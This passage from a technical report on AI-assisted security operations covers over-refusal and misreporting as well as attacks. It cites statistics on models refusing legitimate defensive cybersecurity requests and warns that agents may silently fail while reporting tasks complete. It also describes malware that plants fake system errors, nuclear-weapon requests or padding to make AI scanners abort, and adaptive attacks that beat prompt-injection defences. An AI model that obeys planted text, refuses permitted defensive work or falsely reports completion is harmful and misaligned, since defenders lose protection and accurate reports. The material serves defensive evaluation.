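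After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to add more stop switches. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends them, because every system eventually does something unexpected and operators then need ways to change its behaviour while it runs. But a stop switch is code that usually runs only in emergencies, so a team that adds one to an AI workflow should test it on every kind of action the workflow can take.

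### Malware that tries to halt the analysis

Those outages were accidents, but some malware authors now try to stop AI tools on purpose. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that a typical AI scanner gives the model a short instruction followed by the whole suspicious file, so text in the file can work as a prompt injection.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that gives attackers remote control of a Mac and steals browser data and stored passwords. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to North Korea-aligned activity. The program contains about 3.5 KB of text made up of 38 fake system messages. They report an expired session token, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, along with false warnings about the analysis itself. The formatting around them imitates the markers that analysis software uses to separate its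 own instructions from the file.

According to SentinelLABS, the messages are meant to make the model abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. Earlier malware of this kind used a single planted block. SentinelLABS gives no success rate for the messages.

Other attackers try to trigger a model's safety training. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) reports that a Russia-aligned group put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment in a script it used against a target in Ukraine. The comment does nothing when the script runs, but a model reading it might refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, describes the same trick in a campaign from June. ESET also mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious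 code to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

Cisco's Talos research group provides some evidence on how well this works. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) covers 84 samples from four malware families and reports that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. These techniques include false claims that a file is harmless, so the figure does not measure how often the analysis stopped. Even a lower rate would make the attempt worthwhile, since adding a comment takes almost no effort. Talos found one such comment copied word for word into nine other scripts by at least four actors.

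Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect these messages because they have to be in plain text. But a fake disk error, like LogJack's repair notes, is hard to tell from the real messages that many programs contain.

Whether an interrupted analysis helps the attacker depends on what the surrounding software does next. If it lets through any file the model did not finish analysing, it fails open, and the organisation that installs the malware is harmed. If it holds the file, the attacker only causes a delay, but users also have to wait for legitimate files that the model failed to process.

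### Refusals of ordinary defensive work

A model may also refuse when no attacker has planted anything, because defenders and attackers use many of the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made while defending live systems in an American competition. In 12.2% of cases, the models refused or gave a vague answer without usable detail.

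The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. In the web-server example, this suggests that a model is unlikely to refuse during triage but more likely to refuse when it has to examine the attacker's program or secure the server afterwards.

The models date from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures may not apply to current models. Some newer systems also don't refuse outright. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passes flagged cyber requests to an older model, so the workflow keeps running but with a different model from the one the team tested.

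Stating that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, its refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of this fall could be chance, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time.

The paper reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a mention of authorisation. Its other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, so this is weak evidence. But SOC agents' prompts often state that the agent is authorised to investigate threats, and a team can easily test its prompt with and without that statement.

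A student could reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting the task as complete. They did not test agents, but such a failure could happen wherever code treats a refusal as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Padding and length caps

Gazani and colleagues tested whether padding could exhaust their model's context window. They simulated a failed remote login with a username that contained a stock command to ignore instructions, padded with many random characters. Their SIEM stage sanitized the username and raised a high-severity alert before any model processed it.

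This test was a single login, so it gives no success rate. The username also contained a phrase that the stage's pattern rules match, so the test doesn't show that the length limit would have worked against padding alone.

A length cap reliably limits how much text the model processes, but anything beyond the cap goes unexamined. If the cap is 2,000 characters, an attacker can begin the User-Agent field with 2,000 harmless characters and put the exploit after them. Cloudflare's firewall had a similar gap because it held 128 KB of each request for inspection, while Next.js, a framework built on React, accepts up to 1 MB by default. Raising the cap closes the gap but uses more memory.

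Software can reduce this problem by keeping the start and end of a long field, recording how many characters it removed, and storing the original. It can also mark the record as only partly examined.

### Timeouts and queues

A timeout limits how long one input can occupy the system. It has to be generous because some screening models are slow even on harmless records, and a strict limit would cut off ordinary work. Software commonly retries after a timeout. Because an input may make the model hang every time, the software should stop after a few attempts and move the record to a separate queue for people to review.

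Even a short interruption can leave a long backlog. Suppose *λ* alerts arrive each hour and the workflow can process *μ*. An interruption of *T* hours leaves *λT* alerts waiting. Once the workflow restarts, clearing them takes

*λT* / (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

At 10,000 alerts a day, about 417 arrive each hour. If the workflow can process 500 an hour, a three-hour interruption leaves a backlog of 1,250 alerts, which takes 15 hours to clear. If alerts arrive at least as fast as the workflow can process them, the backlog never clears. An attacker can cause this by sending many suspicious requests, and an alert about the real intrusion may then wait unread while the intruder works. An endless queue therefore has the same effect as failing open, even though no alert has been closed.

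Processing the most severe alerts first and grouping alerts from one source into a single case both help. Neither is a complete solution, because an attacker can imitate severe attacks and use many sources.

### A verdict of "unexamined"

If a workflow allows only two verdicts, "benign" and "malicious", a failed analysis still has to be recorded as one of them. Defaulting to "benign" may let an attacker through, and defaulting to "malicious" may isolate a healthy server. A third verdict, "unexamined", keeps the alert open and records the reason, such as a refusal, a timeout or a shortened field.

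In Gazani and colleagues' system, the model can choose to block an address, delete a file, kill a process or do nothing. If the fallback answer for a blocked record were "none", a program that read only the action field could not distinguish a failed analysis from a harmless alert. Only the extra alert that the system raises would bring the case to an analyst.

An "unexamined" file can stay in quarantine, while an "unexamined" alert should go to a person. Human review adds work, and ESET warns that attackers may push cases to it to cause delays. A SOC should therefore monitor how many cases receive the "unexamined" verdict and investigate any sudden rise.

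A workflow can easily detect a timeout, but a model misled by fake error messages may return a short report that looks complete. The workflow could add a random string to the end of each file, require the model to repeat it, and mark the file as unexamined if the string is missing. A correct string would show that the end of the file reached the model, but the analysis could still be unsound.

### Staged releases and dry runs

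Both companies already released new software in stages, but they didn't do this for the changes that caused these outages. CrowdStrike tried new sensor versions on its own machines and then on early adopters, but released detection rules without those stages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the same difference between its software releases and its configuration changes. Both companies skipped the stages for speed, because rules and settings have to keep up with attackers.

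The companies have since extended staged releases to this data. CrowdStrike now sends each rule to successively larger groups of machines and lets customers choose when to receive updates. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it now releases most configuration changes gradually and rolls them back automatically if monitoring detects a problem. A SOC can release a new model, prompt, policy or detection rule in the same way, starting with a few less important machines.

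In a staged release, the customers who receive a change first bear more of the risk. Cloudflare begins some releases with customers on its free plan. A stage also reveals only problems that occur while it lasts. CrowdStrike's first four rules of the faulty type caused no trouble, and a longer trial of those rules would not have exposed the missing field. More importantly, staged releases protect against a team's own changes but not against text that an attacker sends to every server at once.

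A dry run, such as a trial in log-only mode, is useful only if it runs the same code as the live system. A validator that works from a written definition does not run that code. Dry-run software can also cause failures, as the December outage showed. The tool that Cloudflare turned off evaluated new rules before customers received them, but its test rules ran in the same rule system that handled customers' traffic.

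When an update fails, Cloudflare's software now tries to keep using the last version that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If none is available, the software fails open or closed depending on the service. Bot detection fails open, because Cloudflare considers a website without bot scores better than one that is unavailable. An AI step that can isolate servers can usually rely on an old detection rule but not on an old inventory, as with the web server that had become Tier-0.

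### Stop switches and rollback

A stop switch has to work even when many other systems have failed. During both Cloudflare outages, the company's own security controls blocked staff from tools they needed for the repair. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff. For a SOC agent, the equivalent is a way to revoke its credentials without relying on the agent, its model provider or the login server that the agent might have isolated.

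Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If it has isolated the web server but has not yet started the replacement, the website stays offline. The switch should therefore show which actions the agent has completed, so that someone can finish or reverse them.

Rollback restores a system's settings but often not everything the action changed:

| Action | What a rollback can restore | What it cannot restore |
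|---|---|---|
| Isolate a server | Its network connection | Sales and data lost while it was offline |
| Kill a process | The program, by restarting it | The contents of its memory |
| Delete a file | Nothing, unless a copy exists | The file |
| Restore a machine from backup | Nothing, unless someone copied the disk first | Evidence and recent work on the old disk |
| Send or publish data | The original page, by removing the data | Secrecy, once somebody has read it |
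| Release faulty software | The previous version, for new downloads | Time lost on machines that already crashed |

This table includes two of the three active responses open to Gazani and colleagues' model, deleting a file and killing a process. As safer substitutes, the agent can quarantine a suspicious file and pause a process while other software copies its memory. Pausing a process may still stall a service that depends on it, but an analyst can resume the process.

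## Measuring the reliability of combined guardrails

Rollback cannot restore everything, so a team needs to know in advance how often a harmful action will get past all its guardrails. The usual shortcut is to test each guardrail separately and multiply the miss rates, but the result is often far too low.

### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose an input screen and a model that reviews proposed actions each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If they miss the same attacks, both miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that read the same input:

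*p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates of the two layers, and *φ* is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10%, the combined miss rate is 1% + 9% × *φ*. A correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6%, more than four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combined guardrails on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a guardrail should stop. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models that judged each action.

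| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang also converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers, by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the patterns plus one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1.

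The 1.3% comes from only seven joint misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang concludes only that the test detected no correlation between the patterns and the judges, and does not claim that they are independent. A good chain has few joint failures, so measuring its failure rate takes a much larger test than measuring that of a single layer.

When any layer can stop an action, the chain wrongly refuses fewer valid actions if the layers' errors overlap. For example, if two layers each refuse 2% of valid actions, the chain refuses 2% when both refuse the same ones and 4% when their refusals never overlap.

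### Why layers miss the same attacks

Language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has described any link between the two models.

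Using a second model from another company may therefore not help much. In Yang's test, a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth 1.26 layers. He and Yu's mixed panel did approve only 0.3% of unsafe changes, but its reviewers also had different specialist roles. In a preliminary test with generic roles, the rate rose to 14.8%, so much of the benefit may have come from asking the reviewers different questions.

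Some attacks are also hard for any reader to detect. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to this difficulty, depending on how it is measured. The extreme case is a forged repair note identical to a genuine one, though a layer that checks the asset inventory or the firewall's records has a better chance of catching it.

Testing layers on the same corpus can hide these shared weaknesses. If the developers of two layers worked from the same list of known attacks, both layers may miss attacks that are not on the list, and a test drawn from it will not reveal those misses. Yang's patterns missed 6.2% of the harmful actions in the set their developers had used for tuning, but 52.9% in a separate set about cloud systems and access rights. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, every layer missed more than half, and the misses of paired patterns and judges were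 only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

A lower miss rate for one layer doesn't always improve the chain. Yang added a package of cloud rules, which cut the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. A team choosing a new guardrail should therefore ask how many attacks it catches that the existing ones miss.

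### Testing the assembled chain

Safeguards can also change each other's input, which no formula based on separate tests will capture. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a chatbot and attacked each one separately, then all of them together. With the strongest safeguard removed, 57% of harmful requests got through the remaining six, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate tests.

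Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the instructions the chatbot received, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The chatbot was a small model from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age.

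Something similar could happen in the web-server example if a masking stage removed the exploit along with the suspicious text. The triage model would then correctly classify what was left as harmless, and each layer might pass its own tests.

The result also depends on how the test counts escalations. One of Yang's judges escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Changing the counting method reversed five of Yang's conclusions. If reviewers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment with human testers, the judge and reviewers together would miss 8.7%. A team whose guardrails escalate to human reviewers should include those reviewers in the test.

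### What a test with no failures establishes

Several guardrails in the literature have a measured failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Cases without a failure | The true failure rate could be as high as |
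|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 cases, the 3/*n* shortcut used for detection rules is close enough.

Addington's policy engine allowed no destructive action in 75 runs, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3.9% if the runs were independent. But these were 15 hostile cases run five times each. If five runs of a case always gave the same result, there would be only 15 independent observations, and the bound would be 18%. If the correlation between runs of the same case were 0.5, the 75 runs would be equivalent to about 75 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 25 independent ones, and the bound would be about 11%. Nguyen's provenance-bound gating also had no failures, but it was tested in only eight scenarios, so its true failure rate could be near 31%.

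He and Yu ran each scenario five times and correctly kept those runs together by resampling whole scenarios when they calculated confidence intervals. Distinct scenarios can still be too similar to treat as independent, for example if one person wrote them all from the same template.

A proof, rather than these 15 cases, supports the claim that the Tier-0 rule is reliable against planted text. The cases are still useful for checking the proof's assumptions about the code and the inventory.

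### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

All these bounds assume that future attacks resemble a random draw from the same source as the test cases, but attackers adjust their attacks based on what has worked.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks designed with each defence in mind. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported that almost no attack succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

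Two of the defences work by marking or repeating parts of the prompt. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Four of the other defences were classifiers that screen text. Three of them, including Google's Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. Combining several screens did not stop the attacks either.

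More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

These results are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, access to the confidence score. An outsider writing to a web server's log would normally get much less feedback. The models and defences are also from 2025 or earlier. But a SOC can give feedback unintentionally, because an attacker can often tell whether a server has gone offline or an address has been blocked.

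None of the 12 defences was a permission or rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model. An attacker can't get around such a rule with better wording, but can look for a harmful action that the rule allows, as in the GhostJacking attack on DNS records. An adaptive test of a policy engine should therefore search for permitted actions that cause damage, as well as text that misleads the model.

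Alotaibi and Ahmed provide the closest follow-up from 2026, though they tested mostly different defences on older models. With five of their seven safeguards, an adaptive attack succeeded about as often as with no safeguard. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of attempts by one automated attacker and 19% by another with a thirtieth of the search budget, so testing only the first attacker would have made the system look much safer.

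Canale's adaptive attacker made no further progress against Gemini 4 after its first attempt, but it had only four attempts per case. A failed adaptive attack is evidence only about that attacker with that number of attempts. The formula for zero failures does not apply to adaptive attacks because successive attempts are not independent.

Fixed test sets are useful for comparing two versions of a workflow because both face the same cases. To estimate resistance to a determined attacker, a team needs people or software that can study its defences and keep trying. The team should report the number of attempts, the time spent, and what the attacker could see.

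### What a useful test reports

Besides prompt injection, a test of combined guardrails needs many ordinary incidents, with evidence that is confusing but not planted by an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected incidents involving AI agents. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, but only two of the 72 incidents that happened in practice, 62 of which had no attacker. Victims may not notice or disclose successful attacks, so the real share of attacks could be higher. Even so, agents evidently cause a lot of harm through their own mistakes, such as acting on the wrong machine or exceeding their task.

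For both ordinary and hostile cases, a team should measure the following on the complete workflow:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions executed | Wrong actions that took effect, by severity |
| Attacks missed | Real attacks that the workflow closed or failed to contain |
| Valid actions refused | Correct responses that a guardrail stopped |
| Escalations per day | Requests to people at the SOC's real volume of alerts |
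| Delay | Time from alert to completed response, both typical and slowest |
| Rare inputs | All of the above, separately for each unusual format, language and encoding |

A low rate of wrong actions can make a bad system look good if the evaluation omits how often the system acted. Barnes scores agents on the containment actions they execute, not on what they report doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 45% of the 40 incidents and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%, but much of this gap arose because Sonnet acted less often. Sonnet took containment action in 25 incidents, while GPT-5.2 did so in all 40. Among the incidents where each model acted, Sonnet took a wrong action in 72% and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%.

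Barnes's overall score gives no penalty for failing to contain an attack and caps the penalty for wrong containment. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest score of the four models, although it took a wrong action in 65% of incidents. Barnes warns against using the score alone to decide on deployment.

Evaluations should convert escalation rates into staff time, because even a low rate can occupy several analysts. If a workflow sends 2% of 10,000 daily alerts to a person, and each takes ten minutes, the SOC needs about 33 hours of analysts' time a day. A team without four spare analysts can't operate that workflow safely.

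Averages also hide results for rare inputs. In Barnes's test, obvious planted instructions influenced the models' actions in 0% to 7% of cases, while text adapted to the incident did so in 15% to 25%. The rate for complex or multilingual text was 0% to 10%, but that category also includes multi-step attacks, so there is no separate rate for multilingual text.

If 1% of a company's alerts contain usernames in an unfamiliar alphabet, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten. Even if the guardrails handle all ten correctly, their true failure rate on such alerts could be as high as 26%. A better test set has a fixed number of cases of each rare type, since sixty without a failure would lower that limit to below 5%. It should also include harmless examples, such as legitimate Cyrillic usernames.

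The test data can also contain clues to the answer. In Yang's collection, each action came with a description written by a person, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the threat. One judge missed none of the 87 harmful actions in the cloud set when the descriptions were included, but missed five when they were removed. A SOC that tests on closed incidents should remove the analyst's notes and the final classification.

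If a model grades the results, someone has to check the grader. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave a grader the same prompt repeatedly, and its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of pairs. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, most of them successful attacks. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered most of the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points. For executed actions, ordinary code can usually check the result directly, for example by looking up which machines are isolated.

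### What the standards ask for

Published standards recommend that organisations test AI systems, but leave most of the test design to them. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the American standards institute, calls for measuring performance under conditions similar to real use and recording where the results may not apply. It also calls for evaluating security, showing that the system can fail safely, and monitoring it throughout operation. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) adds testing with simulated attacks, including prompt injection.

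The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user and test whether the access controls around it work. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for developers to carry out security testing before release and to treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again.

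All of these are voluntary, and none includes a minimum number of cases or a request for the joint miss rate of several guardrails. A supplier could follow them and still report zero failures from only eight scenarios. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of distinct cases and the results for the assembled system.

### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, prompt, log format and rules. He and Yu state that a team must re-estimate the remaining risk when models, prompts or the type of work change. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. Upgrading to the newer model would have reduced false alarms but more than quadrupled misses.

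Part of that difference may come from how Yang's software presented the cases. An earlier run, recorded as Sonnet 4.6, produced only six false alarms, but it used different instructions, batch sizes and ways of delivering the cases. Changes to the surrounding software therefore need a new test even if the model stays the same.

A model can also change without the team knowing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service answered 50 of 112 batches with Opus 4.8. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name in a response field. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set but only 32% of those in the tuning set, so its effect could have been mistaken for a difference between the two sets. Workflow software should record the model name from every response and raise an alert when it changes.

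To compare two versions, a team can run both on the same stored cases and examine every case where the results differ, since totals alone can hide these differences. Yang reran a DeepSeek judge with a later model version and slightly different instructions. The judge missed about 8% of 431 harmful actions both times, but 28 actions had a different result. If this happened after an update in a SOC, the new misses might include the attack the SOC most needs to catch.

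Addington recommends replaying archived cases before any change to the policy rules takes effect, and recording the version of the rules with each decision. An emergency rule can skip the replay, but it should expire automatically and somebody should review it afterwards.

When a log format changes, the team also needs new test data, because archived records still have the old format. The team should generate records from the updated software and send them through the whole workflow. Otherwise, a sanitiser such as AIOpsShield could fail on the new records even though every stored case passes.

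Stored cases also become less informative as developers adjust prompts and rules until every case passes. A team can slow this by hiding some cases from the developers and by adding each new incident and successful adaptive attack to the set.
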